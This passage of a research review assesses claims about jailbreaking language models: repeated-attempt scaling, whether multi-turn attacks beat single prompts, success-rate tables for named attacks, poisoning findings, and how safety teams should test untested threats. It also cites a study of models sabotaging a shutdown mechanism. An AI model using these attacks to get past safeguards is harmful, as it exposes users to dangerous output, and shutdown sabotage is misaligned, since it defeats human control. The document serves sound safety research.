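Easy requests break early, so the later part of the curve depends on the hardest ones. A fixed power law would need enough extremely hard requests to slow the curve at every scale. In Biroli's model such requests are rarer, and the exponent keeps rising. When fitted to at most 100 variations and tested on up to 10,000, this model was typically off by a factor of at most about 1.2 in predicting the unbroken share. A power law was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the AI model and the judge.

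Another group had reported that the power law eventually becomes an even faster, exponential fall. Biroli attributes this to the small number of requests in the tests. Once attacks have succeeded on every request except the hardest, the curve describes only that one.

In this case, the early result made attacks look weaker than they were, because a power law fitted to a small test understates what a persistent attacker can do. The claim of a fixed power law has *failed* as a general rule. However, Biroli did not test any leading commercial model, and most of the experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the request, whereas a real attacker would change the text. A check that changed individual characters gave the same general pattern.

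### Whether long conversations are more dangerous

Problems with judges and attempts affect the claim that multi-turn conversations are inherently more dangerous than single prompts. The claim sounds plausible because an attacker can start with innocent questions and gradually approach the harmful one, so no single message looks alarming.

The best-known evidence that human, multi-turn attacks work better is a 2024 study by Li and colleagues. According to the summary in *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025), human red-teamers who could hold a conversation got past strong defences on more than 70% of HarmBench requests, while automated attacks that used one prompt had single-digit success rates. Ha and colleagues took this and similar results as evidence of "the superior effectiveness of human-driven, multi-turn interactions". But the human attackers also differed from the automated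 ones in skill, and each new turn gave them another chance, so the comparison can't show which of these advantages mattered.

Ha and colleagues then took 537 conversations in which a human attacker had succeeded and put the attacker's messages from each one into a single prompt, using three different layouts. The table compares the original conversations with the single prompts.

| Model | Conversation | Single prompt, worst to best layout | Best of the three layouts for each request |
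|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |

According to the abstract, single prompts beat the conversations "by up to 17.5%". That figure comes from the last column, where the single prompt had three tries and the conversation had one. In comparisons of one layout at a time, single prompts did better in six of twelve and worse in the other six.

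The study also used a low threshold for success, counting any answer with a StrongREJECT score of at least 0.25. If only answers with the maximum score count, conversations did better than single prompts in ten of the twelve comparisons. On GPT-4o mini, 31.7% of conversations produced such an answer, compared with 15.6% to 22.9% of single prompts. Conversations may therefore draw out answers that are more harmful, even when they don't reach the 0.25 threshold more often.

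This test shows that an attacker can often deliver a successful attack in one message. But the converted prompts contain wording that people had worked out over many turns, so an attacker limited to one message might not have found the attack.

Other studies count turns in a way that makes multi-turn attacks look more effective. *AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) reports that they raised success by "up to 51%" over single-turn attacks. Its program sends a prompt, reads the refusal and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of turns. Each extra turn is also an extra attempt, so a fair comparison would give the single-turn attack the same number of fresh prompts.

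Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how much attempts and judges matter among many-turn attacks. They ran five attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, first with each attack's own settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges and did not let it start again after a failure. Separately, they counted a success only if three different judges agreed. These are the results for GPT-4o:

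| Attack | Own settings and judge | Limited exchanges | Three judges agree | Both restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo moved from fourth place to first, and Foot-in-the-Door from third to last. Limiting the exchanges lowered ActorBreaker's results most, and the stricter judging lowered Foot-in-the-Door's most. Requiring three judges to agree probably rejects some real successes, because one mistaken judge can overrule the other two. For the other three models too, part of the attacks' reported strength came from more tries or a more lenient judge.

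Zhang and colleagues compare many-turn attacks only with one another, so their main results can't show whether a conversation works better than a single prompt. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *MultiBreak*, and their result supports the original claim. With the same harmful goals and one try each, conversations succeeded more often than single prompts, and the advantage grew with the number of turns.

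Song and colleagues generated many candidate conversations and kept those that worked, while a different program wrote the single prompts, so the conversations had an advantage before the test began. The largest gain they report, 44.8%, comes from categories they picked because single prompts had done worst there. Categories picked for a low score tend to score higher on a second measurement even if nothing has changed.

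The claim that conversations are inherently more dangerous is *unresolved*. The early comparison overstated the effect, but no later one has ruled it out. Researchers could settle the question by giving the same attacker an equal number of replies from the target in two conditions, one that keeps the conversation history and one that starts a new conversation with every prompt. The same content-based judge would score both.

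### Few models, and models that change

Researchers often draw general conclusions from tests on a handful of models. *Jailbreak Foundry* tested 30 attacks on ten models with one judge, and the results varied widely. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, every attack worked on at least half of the requests. On GPT-5.1, success rates ranged from 0% to 94%. One attack that had worked on 88% of requests to GPT-4 never worked on GPT-5.1.

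The averages can also hide serious weaknesses. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had an average ASR of only 9.1%, and half of the attacks never worked on it, but one succeeded 82% of the time. The attack that reached 94% on GPT-5.1 scored 0% on GPT-OSS-120B and 100% on Qwen3 14B. Testing only one of these models could have made the same attack look useless or nearly unstoppable. The experiments with repeated training runs showed that even models with the same design and training data can differ in which jailbreak works best.

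*X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split with conversations converted into single prompts. With 500 prompts per model, the average attack success rate was about 65% on GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B and 47% on Claude Sonnet 4. No prompts succeeded on GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The earlier study of conversions tested none of these five models, and no one could have inferred from its success rates of 59% to 89% for individual layouts that some models would resist completely.

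Companies can also change a commercial model or the filters around it without telling outside researchers. Kim, Ha and colleagues list such updates among the reasons why others may not be able to repeat their results. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. The drop in the success of forum jailbreaks between two 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 is one likely case. However, two attacks from 2023 had almost the same success rates on GPT-4 in the *Jailbreak Foundry* tests as in their original papers, with 64% against 62% for PAIR and 42% against 41.6% for DeepInception. An update could therefore explain a failed retest, but researchers need to show that the model changed.

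### Selective publication and citation

If researchers publish attacks that work and abandon those that don't, the literature will make models look easier to jailbreak than they are. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for jailbreaks. Of the 30 attack success rates that *Jailbreak Foundry* tried to match, 21 were above 80% and none was below 40%. Selective publication could produce that pattern, but so could researchers improving each attack until it works.

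The replications suggest that luck added little to the headline rates in this sample. If many of the published rates had been high because of luck, with unlucky runs left unpublished, new runs of the same attacks should have come out clearly lower on average. They came out about level, or perhaps 2 points lower without the repairs. The replications don't cover attacks that were never published, or models that researchers tried but left out of their papers.

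Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers from major conferences and journals on testing language models for harmful output. Only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 took a definition from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the model judging the outputs, and 23 gave none (some papers fit more than one group). A flaw in a popular judge model can therefore spread through dozens of papers whose authors never chose it deliberately. Agreement among such papers is weaker evidence for a claim than it seems, because they may share the same error.

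Researchers also drop qualifications when they repeat other people's claims, as happened with the results on rare languages, many examples and poisoning. Sometimes the problem starts in the original paper. The introduction to the 2023 transfer study gave an inflated success rate for GPT-4, so even an accurate citation of it would have repeated the inflated figure.

### The claims and their verdicts

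The table lists the main claims, the most decisive retest of each, and the most likely reason the original claim was too strong or remains in doubt. Several causes usually contributed, so the last column is a judgement about which mattered most.

| Claim in its original form | Decisive retest | Verdict | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained with RLHF get harder to red-team as they grow (2022) | Mazeika and colleagues, 2024, with conflicting later tests | *Unresolved* within a model family; *failed* as a rule for comparing developers | One company's models, and a score that the training itself targeted |
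| More capable models are harder to jailbreak | Panfilov and colleagues, 2025 | *Held in a narrower form* | Safety training can outweigh capability |
| More thinking time protects a model (2025) | The 2025 competition to attack AI agents | *Unresolved* | Few controlled comparisons |
| Suffixes are "highly transferable" between models (2023) | Meade and colleagues, 2024 | *Held in a narrower form* | Few target models, and several attempts counted together |
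| Preference-trained models are "extremely hard to jailbreak" (2024) | Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024 | *Failed* | One attack method with a time limit |
| GPT-4 refuses less reliably in rare languages (2023) | Deng and colleagues, 2024; Atil and colleagues, 2025 | *Held* for 2023 models; *held in a narrower form* since | Newer models changed |
| GPT-4 gives "actionable" answers to 79% of translated requests (2023) | Souly and colleagues' StrongREJECT study, 2024 | *Unresolved* | Labels that did not require a useful answer |
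| Longer jailbreak prompts work better (2023 and 2024) | Takemoto, 2024 | *Failed* if it means that length is necessary; otherwise *unresolved* | A sample that forum users had already filtered |
| More examples of compliance make an attack stronger (2024) | Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025 | *Held in a narrower form* | The number of examples and the total length rose together |
| Longer contexts weaken safeguards in general | Hadeliya and colleagues, 2025 | *Failed* | Models react differently |
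| Jailbreaks tend to reduce a model's capabilities (2024) | Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | *Held in a narrower form*; *failed* as a reassurance about the most capable models | Newer models understand disguised requests better |
| Poisoning requires a fixed share of the training data | Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025 | *Failed* | Researchers had built the assumption into their experiments |
| Poisoning requires a near-constant number of documents (2025) | Hu and colleagues, 2026; Pallakonda and colleagues, 2026 | *Held in a narrower form* | The first tests used simple behaviours |
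| Clean data dilutes poisoned data | Clarke and colleagues, 2026 | *Failed* as a general defence | Nobody had tested which clean data was added |
| Conversations are inherently more dangerous than single prompts (2024) | Ha and colleagues, 2025; Song and colleagues, 2026 | *Unresolved* | Human skill, conversation and extra attempts all changed at once |
| Success over repeated tries follows a fixed power law (2024) | Biroli, 2026 | *Failed* as a general rule | Extrapolation from a limited number of tries |

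## How much weight untested threat intuitions deserve

Several of the claims in that table had no decisive test for a year or more, but a safety team usually has to decide sooner. Suppose a colleague suspects that requests in some unusual format will get past a model's safeguards, and nobody has checked. The team can build a defence now, put the idea aside until there is evidence, or spend a little effort testing it.

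### Three ways to treat an untested threat

The argument for defending against a suspected threat before testing whether it is real is that ignoring a real threat may let people do serious harm before anyone notices, while defending against an imaginary one wastes some work. Delay can also rule out some defences. A developer who wants to screen pretraining data for poison has to do it before training the model, and can't take back a model's weights after releasing them.

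*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR AI, comes close to this position. It raises the possibility that even superintelligent systems will remain exploitable, and proposes making systems more robust and developing alignment methods that tolerate faults. Preparing for systems that stay exploitable means acting on a danger that nobody has established.

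The argument for waiting is that effort is limited and many plausible ideas turn out to be wrong. Defences also have side effects, such as more refusals of harmless requests. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a related case about research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, such as deception. They warn that weak evidence can damage trust in the field, produce inefficient policy and lead researchers to solve the wrong problems. One of their examples is a study in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, apparently to preserve themselves. A later investigation traced much of this to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task, which an early defence against self-preservation would not have addressed.

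Gupta and colleagues stop short of telling anyone to ignore untested risks. They want the evidence to be as strong as the claim requires, and they reject holding every paper to the same standard.

More modestly, researchers can use an intuition to decide what to test. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that people often attack models to obtain an "existence proof", an example of bad behaviour that shows a problem exists without measuring how common it is. An intuition can suggest where to look for one. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* that any ability to predict which research ideas in general will work is valuable, because it helps researchers decide which experiments to run first. This approach works less well for threats that are expensive to test, such as poisoning at the scale of the largest models.

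### Why the record gives no failure rate

Waiting would be easier to justify if most threat intuitions failed, but the sixteen claims in the table are not enough to tell whether most do. Five failed outright, and three more failed in one sense but survived or stayed open in another. The failure rate is 31% if only the outright failures count and 50% if the mixed verdicts count too. Leaving out the three wholly unresolved claims raises those figures to 38% and 62%.

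The sixteen claims are not a random sample, because researchers chose which ones to retest. If they favoured claims they doubted, failures will look more common than they are. Even in a random sample of sixteen, five failures would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 14% to 56%.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. Most of these claims were already supported by an experiment when they appeared, and ideas that fail a quick private check are rarely published. An untested hunch may therefore fail more often than these claims did.

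### How well experts predict results

Better evidence about foresight comes from studies in which people recorded their predictions before anyone knew the results. In 2021, Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI results on four benchmarks, which he describes in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). One benchmark measured adversarial robustness, the share of small images a classifier still labels correctly after an attacker slightly alters them. The forecasters expected the record to reach 70.4% by the end of June 2022, but it reached only 66.6%.

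That was a fairly small miss, and the result fell inside the forecasters' 90% range. They did much worse on competition maths, where they expected 12.7% and the record was 50.3%. Robustness was the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the forecast.

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the robustness record had reached 71% by December 2023, up from 44% six years earlier. The level forecast for mid-2022 had therefore been reached by the end of 2023. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) then raised the record to 73.71%. It also reports that people fail to classify many of the altered images that its best model got wrong. Some of the remaining errors may therefore come from attacks that made the image unrecognizable, which is a flaw in the benchmark rather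 than the model. One forecasting question about image classifiers is weak evidence of how well experts can foresee jailbreaks.

Steinhardt's second-year results suggest that how people make a forecast affects its accuracy. In informal conversations the year before, AI experts had badly underestimated progress. When experts gave formal probabilities, with small rewards for accuracy, they appeared to do better than generalist forecasters on maths and general knowledge. Steinhardt thinks the extra effort helped, but he notes experts who choose to register forecasts may also be better forecasters than average.

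Much more data exists on whether researchers can predict replications. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects that repeated 103 published findings in psychology, economics and social science. Before the results came in, other researchers answered a survey and then bet on which findings would replicate. Market prices predicted the outcome correctly for 76 findings, and survey averages did so for 68. Predicting failure every time would have been correct for 52. The bettors were also too optimistic, since their prices implied that 63% of the findings would replicate and only 49% did.

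Some of this foresight probably came from reading the original statistics. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) built a forecast using only the original finding's p-value, and its average squared error was smaller than the markets'. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* reports a similar result, with 76% accuracy for a forecast based on p-values and 69% for the final market price.

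An untested threat has no p-value to guide forecasters, so predictions about new experiments are a closer comparison. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021) asked researchers to bet on 22 hypotheses about innovation in groups. The hypotheses came from established theories, but the experiments were new. Neither the market nor a survey predicted the outcomes well, though with only 22 hypotheses and 39 traders, the study could easily have missed a modest ability to predict them.

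Wen and colleagues tested how well experts could predict the results of AI research. They showed the experts descriptions of two methods from published papers and asked which had scored better on a set of benchmarks. Their example of the task compares two jailbreaking methods, but the human test covered other topics, such as reasoning, agents and alignment. Five researchers judged each of 45 pairs, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. Accuracy rose to only 60% when the team counted just the best-performing researcher on each topic, chosen using the same answers.

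This result has limits. The pairs were chosen to be difficult, the experts spent about nine minutes on each one, and with only 45 pairs, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. Choosing between two serious methods may also be harder than guessing whether a weakness exists. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), which compiles 11,488 such pairs, describes the outcomes as "very hard to predict" but adds that researchers routinely form useful intuitions from earlier work.

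None of these studies asked experts to predict whether a suspected jailbreak would work. Still, they suggest that an expert's hunch about something new is worth investigating but is a poor reason to assign a probability close to 0 or 1.

### A worked decision

An example shows how much that probability matters. All the numbers here are invented:

- Building a defence costs 10.
- Leaving a real threat undefended costs 50.
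- A test costs 1. It detects 80% of real threats and wrongly flags 10% of false ones.

Let p be the probability that the threat is real, as judged before any test. Ignoring the threat costs 50p on average. Defending without a test always costs 10. If the team tests first and builds the defence only after a positive result, the average cost is:

cost = 1 + 10 × [0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)] + 50 × 0.2p = 2 + 17p

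The 1 is the cost of the test. The next term is the cost of the defence multiplied by how often the test flags a threat. The last term is the damage from real threats that the test misses.

At p = 0.4, the test gives a positive result 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 38% of the time, so the defence adds 3.8 to the expected loss. The test misses a real threat 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of the time, which adds another 4. The total is 1 + 3.8 + 4 = 8.8. At p = 0.1, the same steps give 1 + 1.7 + 1 = 3.7.

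| Probability that the threat is real | Ignore it | Defend untested | Test first and follow the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 | 3.7 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 10 | 8.8 |
| 0.9 | 45 | 10 | 17.3 |

At p = 0.9, following the test is a mistake. After a negative result, the probability that the threat is real is still:

(0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.18 ÷ 0.27 = 67%

Defending is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 10 ÷ 50 = 20%. The team should therefore defend whether the test result is positive or negative, so running the test would only add 1 to the total cost.

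With these numbers, ignoring the threat is best when p is below about 6%, testing first is best from there to about 47%, and defending at once is best above that. Overconfidence can lead a team to the wrong choice. If its experts put p at 55%, that would call for defending at once. But if they are overconfident by 14 percentage points, as the bettors on replications were on average, p is really 41% and testing first is better.

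The damage from a real threat matters just as much. If it were 500 instead of 50, testing would give the lowest expected loss only when the probability that the threat is real is between about 0.5% and 7.5%. Above that range, the team should defend at once, because a real threat that the test missed would do too much damage. Acting early against a catastrophic threat can therefore be justified even when the threat is probably not real.

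The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. Attackers adapt, so a test built from known attacks may catch fewer real threats than the team thinks. If the test detected only 50% of real threats, testing first at p = 0.4 would cost 1 + 2.6 + 10 = 13.6, which is more than defending without a test. Tests also go out of date, and a new model or attack may require another one. Two more tests would cost more than the 1.2 that testing saved at p = 0.4, unless they caught something the first had missed.

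The model also assumes the defence works completely and protects against only one threat. A partial defence is worth less. A defence that covers several threats, such as a filter on harmful answers, may be worth building even if each threat is unlikely.

### Dangers and reassurances

A team that doubts an untested danger can easily become confident that the danger doesn't exist. If nobody has shown whether an unusual format defeats a model's safeguards, the team has reason to be unsure either way. Rejecting a weak argument for the danger should only return the team's estimate of the risk to what it was before the argument, which may still be well above zero.

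In the worked example, a 6% chance that the threat is real is enough to justify a test, so the team could reasonably skip one only if it were about 94% certain that the threat is not real. This is why Zhu and colleagues advise that safety cases should not rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

General reassurances are also easier to refute than warnings. A single successful attack disproves the claim that no attack can get past safety training, while the claim that a particular attack can do so holds up if it works on some models. Of the sixteen claims in the table, eight describe dangers, and one of those failed outright. The other eight made attacks look harder, weaker or less useful, and four of those failed outright. This split fits the argument but is weak evidence for it, because with so few claims, chance alone would produce one at least this uneven about 28% of the time.

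Testing can only partly support a reassurance that an attack won't work. If the attack fails on all of n requests, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 6% for 50 requests. The test also provides no evidence about attacks the team didn't try.

A team that defended against every danger someone can imagine would run out of money or ship a model that refuses far too much. It is reasonable to leave a threat undefended because it is unlikely or would do little harm, as long as the team doesn't treat the lack of a test as evidence of safety.

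### How to test a threat intuition

Before the test, a team should write down its prediction and the result that would count against it. A team that suspects a model is easier to jailbreak in Swahili might predict that, with one attempt per request, the model will give usable harmful answers to at least 5 percentage points more requests in Swahili than in English. The prediction fails if the 95% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely below 5 points. Chang and colleagues set similar rules in advance for their study of repeated training runs.

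Writing this down also shows how large the test must be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, the team needs roughly this many requests in each language:

n = 7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 430

The 7.84 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detection. Using the same requests in both languages can reduce the number needed, but a test with 50 requests would often miss a difference of this size.

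When a test finds no effect, the report should say what the test could have missed. Pal did this when testing whether a jailbreak's success depends on where the request seems to come from. He sent the same jailbreak prompts through servers in Tokyo, Mumbai, San Francisco, Moscow and Berlin, and detected no effect. But the test could only detect a shift of at least about 5 to 8 percentage points in a single city, and requests to most of the models went through a gateway that may have hidden the city from the company running the model. A large effect is therefore unlikely for requests sent this way, but a small one remains possible.

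The team also needs to decide what kind of claim it is testing. Gupta and colleagues distinguish claims about behaviour, its practical impact and its cause, and ask for different evidence for each. In the Swahili example, a count of non-refusals would support only a claim about behaviour.

Judges need checking on the particular models and attacks in the test. Chouldechova and colleagues show why with a simple formula. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be:

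measured ASR = (share of real successes caught × α) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − α))

In their example, attacks really succeed half the time on two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured rates still come out at 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on one model, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the other. Quoting a single accuracy figure for the judge would hide the problem. If the team has measured both error rates on a labelled sample, it can correct for them:

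α = (measured ASR − share wrongly flagged) ÷ (share caught − share wrongly flagged)

For the first model, that gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5, the true rate.

Scoring problems are common in practice. Among the twelve models Pal tested, the judge agreed least with a human checker on those with the highest attack success rates. Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of responses from models trained to misbehave, changing only the judge and how they applied the cutoff. The share of responses they counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

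A fair comparison of attacks also gives each one the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken unequal attempts to judging a new drug by survival after two years and the old one by survival after three. The model's settings should match too. The researchers sampled responses to 100 harmful requests from two Llama 2 models at 49 settings, some of which made the output more random. The average success rate on a single try stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings. But with 49 tries at each request, the attack success rate rose with randomness, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Someone who compares models using one setting for each could mistake this effect for a difference in safety.

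Changing one factor at a time makes the result easier to explain, and a harmless control helps rule out other causes. Gupta and colleagues trained a small Llama model on harmless but unusual material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and their judge counted 5.88% of its coherent responses as misaligned. Without that control, a researcher who saw a similar rate after training on harmful data might blame the harmful content for all of it. In a jailbreak test, the control might be the same request with harmless text of equal length or in an equally unusual format.

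The team should run the test on its own model, with the filters that users will face, because even models trained on the same data can differ in which jailbreak works best. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) concludes that attacking a system to find its weaknesses "cannot be a one-time endeavor", especially when the system's structure changes. A sensible minimum is to rerun the test after each release, and sooner if a much stronger attack appears.

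One negative retest shouldn't settle whether a prediction is wrong. Vu and Faridani estimate what happens in experimental economics when researchers repeat a finding that only just reached significance, using a sample of the same size. The probability that the real effect is close to zero rises only from 16% to 21% if the repeat fails, but falls to 2% if it succeeds. A failed repeat changes the probability so little because studies of that size often miss real effects. Jailbreak tests are usually cheaper to enlarge than experiments on people, so a team with an unclear result can run a bigger test, provided it decides beforehand how many requests to use.
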